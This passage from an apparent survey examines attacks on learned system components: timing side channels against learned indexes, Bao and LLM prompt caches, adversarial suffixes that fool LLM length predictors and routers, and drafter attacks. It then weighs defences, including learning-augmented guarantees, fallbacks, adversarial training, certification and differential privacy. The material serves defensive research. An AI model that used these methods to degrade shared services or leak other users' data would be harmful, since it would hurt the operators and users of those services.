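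Timing works only if the decision changes the response time enough to stand out from the noise. Averaging n measurements divides random noise by √n. Suppose network delays vary by about 10 milliseconds. If a decision changes the response time by 1 millisecond, 100 measurements reduce the noise to the size of the difference, and a few thousand make the difference clear. For a difference of 33 nanoseconds, typical of a learned index, reducing the noise to that size would take about 90 billion measurements. An attacker on the same machine has far less noise to average out.

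Bao is one of the cases most favourable to the attacker. Schuster and colleagues' attacker first runs the target query under each possible plan on a copy of the database. For complex queries, the plans' running times differ so much that a clock accurate to one second is enough to tell which plan Bao chose. Recovering this hidden decision removes the first obstacle for that query.

Language-model servers also leak information through timing. *InputSnatch* (2024) used timing to work out how much of a request's beginning was already in a shared cache, and got the length right 87 per cent of the time for requests of specified lengths. *Mirage* (2026) measured how well a classifier could tell a cached request from an uncached one on an undefended server running Llama-3-8B. The classifier scored 0.90 using the pauses between tokens and 0.99 using the full timing record, where 0.5 is guessing and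 1 is perfect. Repeating the probe made the signal clearer still.

Repeating a probe can also spoil the measurement. In the *Mirage* tests, the researchers set the state of the cache before each probe. A real attacker's first probe may fill the cache, so the second is fast whatever other users have done. Shumailov and colleagues suspect that something similar happened on Azure, where slow inputs often became fast when sent again.

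To craft an input using response times, an attacker must be able to tell whether a small change helped, so the time must vary gradually with the input. A translator's response time does, because each extra output token adds a little time, which is why a genetic algorithm could succeed on Azure. Each run still took up to 25,000 queries, with a pool of 500 inputs over 50 rounds. A router's response time may reveal which model produced the answer, but not how close the score was to the threshold. The wait at a scheduler also depends on other users' requests, so it is poor feedback unless the server is quiet.

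Speculative decoding looks more promising for an attacker, because streamed answers leak the number of accepted tokens, which is close to what a drafter attack tries to lower. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use this count to optimise a suffix directly against a deployed system, without a substitute model. They leave the idea to future work, but if it works, drafter attacks will no longer require the white-box access assumed in the table.

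### Whether information flow is enough

Schuster and colleagues say that adversarial inputs require either an information flow from the attacker's input to the output or a non-robust model. Read literally, the "or" means that almost any component meets the test. A prediction that didn't depend on the request would be useless, so every useful component that handles an attacker's requests has this information flow.

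An attack can work only if the attacker's input reaches the learned component. In the Db2 example, the condition on column C8 never reaches the neural network, so no choice of text pattern can change the network's output. Whether reaching the component is enough depends on the attack.

A learned index can be as robust as its designers promised and still reveal something about other people's data. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment on the PGM-index, an attacker owned 100 keys in an index and timed lookups of those keys only. The other keys came either from one broad bell curve or from 50 narrow ones. With the error limit ε set at 128, the attacker's lookups averaged 158 nanoseconds in the first case and 124 in the second, because the index usually needed three levels for the first set of keys and two for the second. Every prediction was within its guaranteed limit in both cases. The test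 was easy, since the attacker only had to distinguish two very different distributions.

An attacker's flow of inputs can also be enough for an attack when users compete for space. In a mixture-of-experts layer with a capacity limit, for example, the attacker's tokens can fill an expert and displace the victim's token, even though the gate makes no error.

An attack that works through a wrong prediction requires both that the prediction depend on the request and that the model err on some acceptable request. If a scheduler's length predictor were always right, no suffix could make a long job look short, however strongly the prediction depended on the text. Learned Bloom filters, routers and length predictors meet both conditions.

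Even if a model is not robust, its errors may do little harm, because the procedure around it can limit their effect. Binary search does this in a recursive model index, and checking does it in speculative decoding. In ALEX, however, the surrounding procedure turns a modest error into a crash.

A better test for this kind of attack would therefore require both conditions, and also that the system's response to the error causes harm. Semantic caches fit even this test awkwardly, because the embedding model may correctly score two questions as similar even though they need different answers.

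### Removing the model, and removing the optimisation

A conventional system may also meet these conditions, so only a careful comparison with the non-learned baseline can show whether learning is to blame. In the PGM-index experiment, a B-tree also gave different lookup times for the two sets of keys, 112 and 99 nanoseconds, which alone would suggest that B-trees leak as well. Schuster and colleagues then repeated the test, rebuilding each index between lookups to remove the traces that earlier lookups leave in the processor's cache. The B-tree's times became practically identical, at 185.2 and 185.5 nanoseconds, while the PGM-index's times still differed by about 52 nanoseconds.

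In the same kind of check on Bao, many queries ran much faster with learning on if Bao had already trained on them. With learning off, earlier queries made hardly any difference, so the database's ordinary caching couldn't explain the leak.

Few of the other studies separate the causes this clearly. The closest are the tests of JIL on a first-come, first-served server and of Speedbump on prompt lookup. Much of the effect remained in both tests without the trained component.

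The scope of Schuster and colleagues' survey also depends on the choice of baseline. The survey leaves out adversarial inputs for learned database configuration, where a model chooses settings such as memory cache size, because those settings are unlikely to be less robust than ones chosen by hand. Its exclusion of job schedulers is harder to defend after the attacks on Decima and TRAIL.

Random input is a useful second baseline because it shows whether an attacker needs optimisation. On one of Shumailov and colleagues' language tasks, sponge examples used 27 times as much energy as natural text, but random strings of the same length used 13.5 times as much. For image classifiers, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that simple attacks derived from uniform surfaces do about as well as optimised sponges and take a fraction of the time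 to compute. In DeepSloth, however, random noise lowered the networks' exit scores by at most about 3 per cent, so optimisation was essential.

If the random-text baseline causes most of the damage, people can carry out the attack without a model or a graphics processor, and ordinary users may trigger it by accident. If the attack harms the conventional baseline as much as the learned system, replacing the model won't help, and the operator has to fix whatever the two systems have in common.

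## Defences

A defence for a learned component can limit the harm from a wrong prediction, make predictions harder for an attacker to change, or restrict what one user's data can affect or reveal. Limits on harm have the strongest theoretical support because they can hold whatever the model predicts. Most of the other defences come from research on image classifiers or privacy, and few researchers have tested them on learned components.

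### Renting, buying and untrusted predictions

Algorithms with untrusted predictions use a model's prediction but keep a worst-case guarantee that holds even if the prediction is wrong. In the standard example, the rent-or-buy problem, a company needs a server for an unknown number of days and can rent one for 1 a day or buy one for 100. It should buy on the first day if it will need the server for at least 100 days, and rent if it will need it for less. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. The company then pays at most 199 when buying on the first day would have cost 100, so it never pays more than twice the optimum.

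If the company trusts the prediction outright, there is no such limit. When the model predicts 50 days and the need lasts 10,000, the company rents throughout and pays 10,000 instead of 100. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 paper) restores a limit by letting the prediction only shift the purchase date. The company chooses λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the model. If the model predicts at least 100 days, the company buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ.

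Suppose renting costs 1 a day, buying costs 100, and λ = 0.5. The company then buys on day 50 if the model predicts a long need and on day 200 if it predicts a short one. If the need is long and the model predicts this correctly, the company pays 149 instead of 100. An attacker can do more damage by making a 50-day need look long, so that the company pays 149 instead of 50, or by making a long need look short, so that it pays 299 instead of 100. In general, the cost is at most 1 + λ times the optimum when the prediction is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times when it is arbitrarily wrong.

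| λ | Purchase day if the model predicts a long need | Purchase day if it predicts a short one | Limit when the prediction is right | Limit when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 125 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 (ignores the prediction) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

Researchers call the two limits consistency and robustness. Robustness here refers to the system's cost, so a system can be robust even if its model is not robust to attack. According to *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, no deterministic rule can improve one limit without worsening the other when the purchase price is large. Using a prediction therefore makes the system less secure. At λ = 0.5, the worst-case cost rises from twice the optimum to three times.

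Choosing the purchase date at random improves both limits. For λ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give about 1.27 and 2.61. But the proof assumes an adversary who can't see the random choice. An attacker whose demand decides the outcome may well see it, for instance by noticing that a new server has started, and can then immediately stop sending work. If the company instead chooses at random between following the prediction blindly, with 90% probability, and using the safe rule, its expected cost still has no limit.

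Kumar and colleagues also prove that small errors do little harm. If the prediction is off by η days, the ratio to the optimal cost is at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × optimal cost)

With λ = 0.5 and an optimal cost of 100, an error of 10 days adds at most 0.2. This is reassuring if errors are accidental, but an attacker chooses η, so only the worst-case limit matters under attack.

### What a cost guarantee leaves out

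A worst-case guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's method or knowledge, but it limits a total or an average, not the effect on each user. In scheduling, the usual method that needs no predictions is round robin, which gives every unfinished job an equal share of the processor. For jobs that arrive together, its total completion time is at most twice the optimum. The table applies round robin to the earlier example, in which three benign jobs compete with an attacker's job of length 400.

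| Job | Finish with correct predictions | Finish when the attacker's job looks short | Finish with round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, length 100 | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Benign, length 200 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Benign, length 300 | 600 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Attacker's, length 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Average | 500 | 650 | 750 |

The average is better under attack than under round robin, the conventional method. But every benign job finishes at least as early under round robin as under attack, and two finish sooner. An operator who cares about fairness between users would therefore prefer round robin here, although a guarantee about the average gives no reason to choose it.

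Performance guarantees don't prevent leakage. Schuster and colleagues extracted information from the PGM-index despite its proved bounds, and their attack on Bao did not rely on worst-case behaviour. These guarantees also don't cover a semantic cache that returns a planted answer, because the harm is not a loss of performance.

A guarantee for one component doesn't extend to the whole system. Suppose a misled query optimiser picks plans so bad that even the best schedule for them takes ten times as long as the original optimum. A scheduler that stays within three times the best schedule for the jobs it receives is then only guaranteed to stay within 30 times the original optimum. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* shows that calculating this combined bound requires knowing how much each stage can worsen the next one's task, which the components' own guarantees don't specify.

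Many learned components have no guarantee of this kind, and the same survey finds none for ALEX, Decima or Bao. Bao can choose only from the conventional optimiser's plans, but this does not limit how bad its choice can be. A guarantee can sometimes be added to an existing system. Researchers added a guard procedure to LRB and Parrot, two learned systems that decide what to remove from a cache, and proved a limit on how badly the combination can perform under stated assumptions about the predictions.

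### The price of mispredicted job sizes

*Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) calculates how much inaccurate predictions of job length increase waiting time. The price of misprediction is the average waiting time with predicted lengths divided by the average with true lengths. In the paper's main example, a job of length x gets a random prediction that averages x but is often several times too low or too high. For a fixed batch of jobs, this ratio is 4/3, compared with 2 for a scheduler that ignores length.

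When jobs keep arriving, the benefit of predicting their lengths depends on how busy the server is. At 99 per cent load, a job spends an average of 18.5 units of time in the system if the scheduler uses the true lengths, 29.1 if it uses the predictions, and 100 if it takes jobs in order of arrival. At 50 per cent load, the three figures are 1.71, 1.79 and 2.00, so both the predictions and an attack on them matter much less.

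The errors in this analysis are random, but another of Mitzenmacher's formulas gives an idea of what deliberate ones could do. Suppose jobs have only two lengths, s and ℓ. If p is the chance that a short job looks long and q the chance that a long job looks short, then

price of misprediction ≤ 1 + (p + q) × (√(ℓ/s) − 1) / 2

Suppose long jobs are 100 times as long as short ones, and the predictor mislabels 10 per cent of each kind. The expected waiting time is then at most 1.9 times what it would be with perfect predictions. If attackers own all the long jobs and make every one look short, the limit rises to 5.95 times. Running the jobs in random order gives a limit of 5.5 times, so under such an attack the operator might do better to ignore the predictions.

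Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025) point out in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* that a long job predicted to be short delays many other jobs, while a short job predicted to be long delays only itself. Operators hardening a length predictor should therefore focus mainly on the first error, which is also the one an attacker tries to cause.

Their survey reports that no scheduler can keep the average time within a constant factor of the optimum if prediction errors have no limit. One simple rule gives each job a fixed priority based on its original prediction and lets new jobs with shorter predictions interrupt it. If every prediction lies between β and α times the true length, this rule stays within 1.5 × α/β times the optimum. JIL, the attack on TRAIL, cut the better probe's average prediction by a factor of about 8.7. If predictions were exact before the attack and every attack cut them by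 this factor, the rule would guarantee only about 13 times the optimum. The proof also assumes random jobs and predictions. Related work that allows worst-case jobs proves a bound that grows slightly faster than the error factor.

Running the job with the shortest predicted remaining time has no such limit, even when the errors are bounded. Once a job runs longer than predicted, its predicted remaining time is zero or less, so no other job can interrupt it. A variant that lowers the job's priority again after that point stays within 3.5 × α/β.

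### Fallbacks and guardrails

Most systems that handle wrong predictions rely on run-time checks without a proven guarantee, such as Redshift's timer for its queue of short queries. Mitzenmacher and Shahout describe a scheduler called DelayPredict that uses a similar timer. It runs every job in order of arrival for up to a fixed time. It predicts lengths only for jobs that haven't finished by then, which it moves behind the others. This is meant to reduce the overhead of prediction, but it also protects short jobs.

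Suppose the limit is 100 and the attacker's job from the table arrives just before the three benign ones. The shortest benign job then finishes at 200 instead of 500. After that, a false prediction still puts the attacker's job ahead of the other two, which finish at 800 and 1,000. On a language-model server, the extra interruptions would also use memory or computing time.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* warns that a fallback to a conventional method doesn't inherit that method's guarantee. A check helps only if the warning sign appears while the system can still undo the decision. A scheduler can pause a job that runs too long, but a company can't return the server it bought, and a semantic cache can't take back an answer that a user has read.

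*Assured autonomy* (2025), which deals with autonomous systems in general, proposes responding in stages. A breach of a hard threshold restricts the system's actions, repeated breaches return it to a conservative policy, and persistent high risk requires human approval. Operators have to set the thresholds by weighing missed detections against false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload. The early stages could suit learned components, but many of these decide in microseconds, so a person could approve only lasting changes, such as switching the model off.

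If a few bad predictions trigger a fallback that switches the model off for everyone, an attacker can target the fallback by causing those predictions on purpose. In Mitzenmacher's example at 99 per cent load, falling back to serving jobs in order of arrival would raise the average time a job spends in the system from 29.1 to 100. Applying the fallback only to the suspicious request or user avoids this.

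Schuster and colleagues considered blocking users whose insertions split too many of ALEX's nodes, but did not build or test this defence. It requires linking each request to a user, and an index usually doesn't receive that information. A fast attack is easy to spot, because ALEX used little more than 10 GB in their normal workload and passed 100 GB within about two minutes under attack. But a patient attacker can insert keys more slowly, mix them with ordinary requests, and open another account if blocked.

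### Training against the attack

Ordinary training makes a model's average loss small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst input an attacker could send in place of each training example:

minimise the average of max L(f(u′), y′) over all requests u′ that could replace u

Here u is a request from the training data, f is the model including the steps that compute its features, and y′ is the correct prediction for the altered request u′. The method does not slow predictions, which suits small, fast models. Training takes longer, however, and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs, which matters for a component whose purpose is to be fast on those inputs.

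Dai and colleagues suggest adversarial training for length predictors but do not test it, and it would take a lot of computation. Their attack evaluates up to 1,920 candidate suffixes per request, so attacking 10,000 training requests once would take up to about 19 million evaluations. A suffix can also change the real length of the answer, so the language model would have to answer each altered request to supply the new length, y′. The attacks would have to be repeated as training changed the probe.

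Dai and colleagues also suggest a consistency check, which compares the predictions for slightly altered versions of a request and sends the request to a fallback if they differ too much. This adds several predictions per request. An attacker who knew about the check could search for a suffix that lowers the predictions for all the versions together, and no experiment shows how hard that would be. Similar methods defend against adversarial suffixes that make a model give unsafe answers, but Dai and colleagues note that these methods don't protect the prediction a scheduler uses.

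Detectors have had somewhat more testing. Attackers with white-box access who adapted their attacks to RerouteGuard, the detector for routers, still succeeded in more than a quarter of attempts.

A simpler approach is to use less of the prediction. Dai and colleagues tested prediction floors and grouping, which give many requests the same value. Their main experiments don't include suffixes optimised against these rules, although an attacker who already aims for the lowest possible prediction may gain little from optimising against them.

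Such coarse predictions need not slow honest users' jobs much. Mitzenmacher and Shahout describe schedulers that receive a one-bit prediction of whether each job is short or long. In a simulation at 95 per cent load, jobs spent an average of 20 units of time in the system when served in order of arrival, 10.4 with one-bit predictions and 8.4 with full predictions. One-bit predictions gave about five-sixths of the reduction achieved with full ones. An attacker still gains by pushing a job's prediction below the threshold between long and short, but lowering it further has no effect.

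### Certified bounds

Certification proves that no permitted change can move a prediction by more than a certain amount. For a linear model with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, if each input can change by at most ε, the prediction can change by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Suppose a router gives a query a score of 0.30 and its threshold for using the strong model is 0.50. If a proof shows that no permitted change to the query can move the score by more than 0.15, no such change can send the query to the strong model. The proof only has to show that the score stays on the same side of the threshold, not that the score is accurate.

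The limits calculated for a deep network are often too loose to prove it safe, even when it is. A proof may also cover very little. Each proof for Decima, the cluster scheduler, applies to one cluster state, so an operator would have to repeat the work for other states and after retraining.

Attacks on text are even harder to defend against. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prefixes, and there is no natural threshold ε that separates small changes from large ones.

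Randomised smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and uses the most common result, without analysing the network. If the majority is large enough, a statistical argument proves that no small change to the input could have reversed it. The repeated predictions take too long for fast components. In Sato and colleagues' YCSB test, the PGM-index saved about 0.15 microseconds per lookup compared with a B+-tree, and even a few dozen extra evaluations would take longer than that. A router has more time for them, because the answer that follows often takes seconds.

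In 2022, Schuster and colleagues listed robust training and smoothing among the possible defences for learned systems, but did not measure how well either would work or what drawbacks it would have.

### Why a shared model leaks

Access controls in a database keep one user from reading another's records, but the users still share the index, the query optimiser and the configuration settings. When these components learn from everyone's data, they pass information from one user to another.

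The leak from Bao is hard to avoid because the time a user saves when a colleague has already run the same query can also reveal that the colleague ran it. More generally, any speed that one user gains from another's data is a signal about that data. Schuster and colleagues conclude that some leakage is inherent in a learned component that several users share.

Constant-time responses remove the timing signal by making every request take as long as the slowest one. To hide the slowdown caused by Sato and colleagues' attack, a PGM-index would have to answer every query at the slower speed, which is hardly better than a B+-tree's. The loss could be much larger for a query optimiser, because running times differ far more between plans.

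Constant-time responses cancel only the gain in speed. The PGM-index would still take far less memory than the B+-tree, and a query that finishes early would still free the processor for other work. Rounding response times up to a few fixed values keeps some of the speed gain but leaks some information. With four values, each response reveals at most two bits, though an attacker can collect more by sending more queries. Hiding sizes can also add a lot of overhead, as padding packets did in speculative decoding.

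### Separate models for separate users

Giving each customer, or tenant, a separate model stops one tenant's data from changing another's predictions. The extra memory is often small. Db2's largest networks have about 9,600 parameters, or 38 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter, so giving each of a thousand tenants one such network would take 38 megabytes.

The loss of shared experience matters more. Schuster and colleagues' simulation of Bao trained the model on 100 queries at a time. If 50 equally active users each had a separate model, each model would take 50 times as long to collect 100 queries. Separate semantic caches similarly prevent users from reusing one another's cached responses. Separating models or caches by company also leaves colleagues able to spy on one another, as in the hospital example.

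Separate models don't protect a shared queue, because in an attack like JIL the attacker's own request misleads the predictor, and others are harmed because they compete for the same server. Dai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, reserving part of the server for waiting requests. If the server in the scheduling example reserved half its time for the benign jobs while the attacker's job ran, the benign jobs would finish at 200, 600 and 1,000, and the attacker's job would finish at 800 instead of 400.

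### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. It requires that, for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Training meets this condition by adding random noise. The privacy loss is measured by ε, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a colleague ran a certain query once. After studying a model trained with ε = 1, the attacker can be at most 73 per cent sure. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 52 per cent. If the colleague ran the query 20 times, the losses of 0.1 add up to ε = 2 and the limit rises to 88 per cent.

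Differential privacy prevents any single query from having much influence on the model, but Bao is useful because it can speed up a query after seeing it once. This conflict is milder for a model like Db2's, which summarises many rows.

The privacy guarantee hides whether a particular key is in an index, but not the overall distribution of keys, which hardly depends on any one of them. The attack on the PGM-index revealed this distribution for other users' keys. Noise in the index's segments could also push prediction errors past the index's limit, unless the index searched a wider range, which would make it slower.

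In 2022, Schuster and colleagues knew of no work that had tried differential privacy on learned systems, and they called its effect on performance an open question. Tirmazi later tried to protect individual records in Bloom filters by adding noise in the form of random decoys.

### Tracking information flows

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data, such as the name of the user it came from. Every value the system computes inherits the labels of its inputs. If a response to one user carries another user's label, the system can block it or warn the developer. The same method can track a user's influence over the system's values as well as leaks of private data. In TRAIL, a label for user-controlled text would pass from the prompt to the hidden states, the predicted length and then the request's priority, which is the path JIL exploits.

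Training mixes users' data, so once Bao has trained on all its users' queries, the model and every plan it chooses carry all their labels. Strict blocking would stop the database from answering anyone, so the method is more useful at first for examining a design. Schuster and colleagues observe that designers of learned systems often analyse worst-case costs but never information flows, and ask them to report both.

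To use tracking while the system runs, developers need approved steps that can remove a label. Training with differential privacy could remove a secrecy label, and a check for hostile input could remove the label for user control. Labelling everything by hand is a burden, but Schuster and colleagues think developers could reduce it by labelling whole processing steps or the arrays of numbers that pass between them. They describe the combination as entirely unstudied and leave open how a differentially private step should change the label, since it reduces what the data reveal but doesn't eliminate it.
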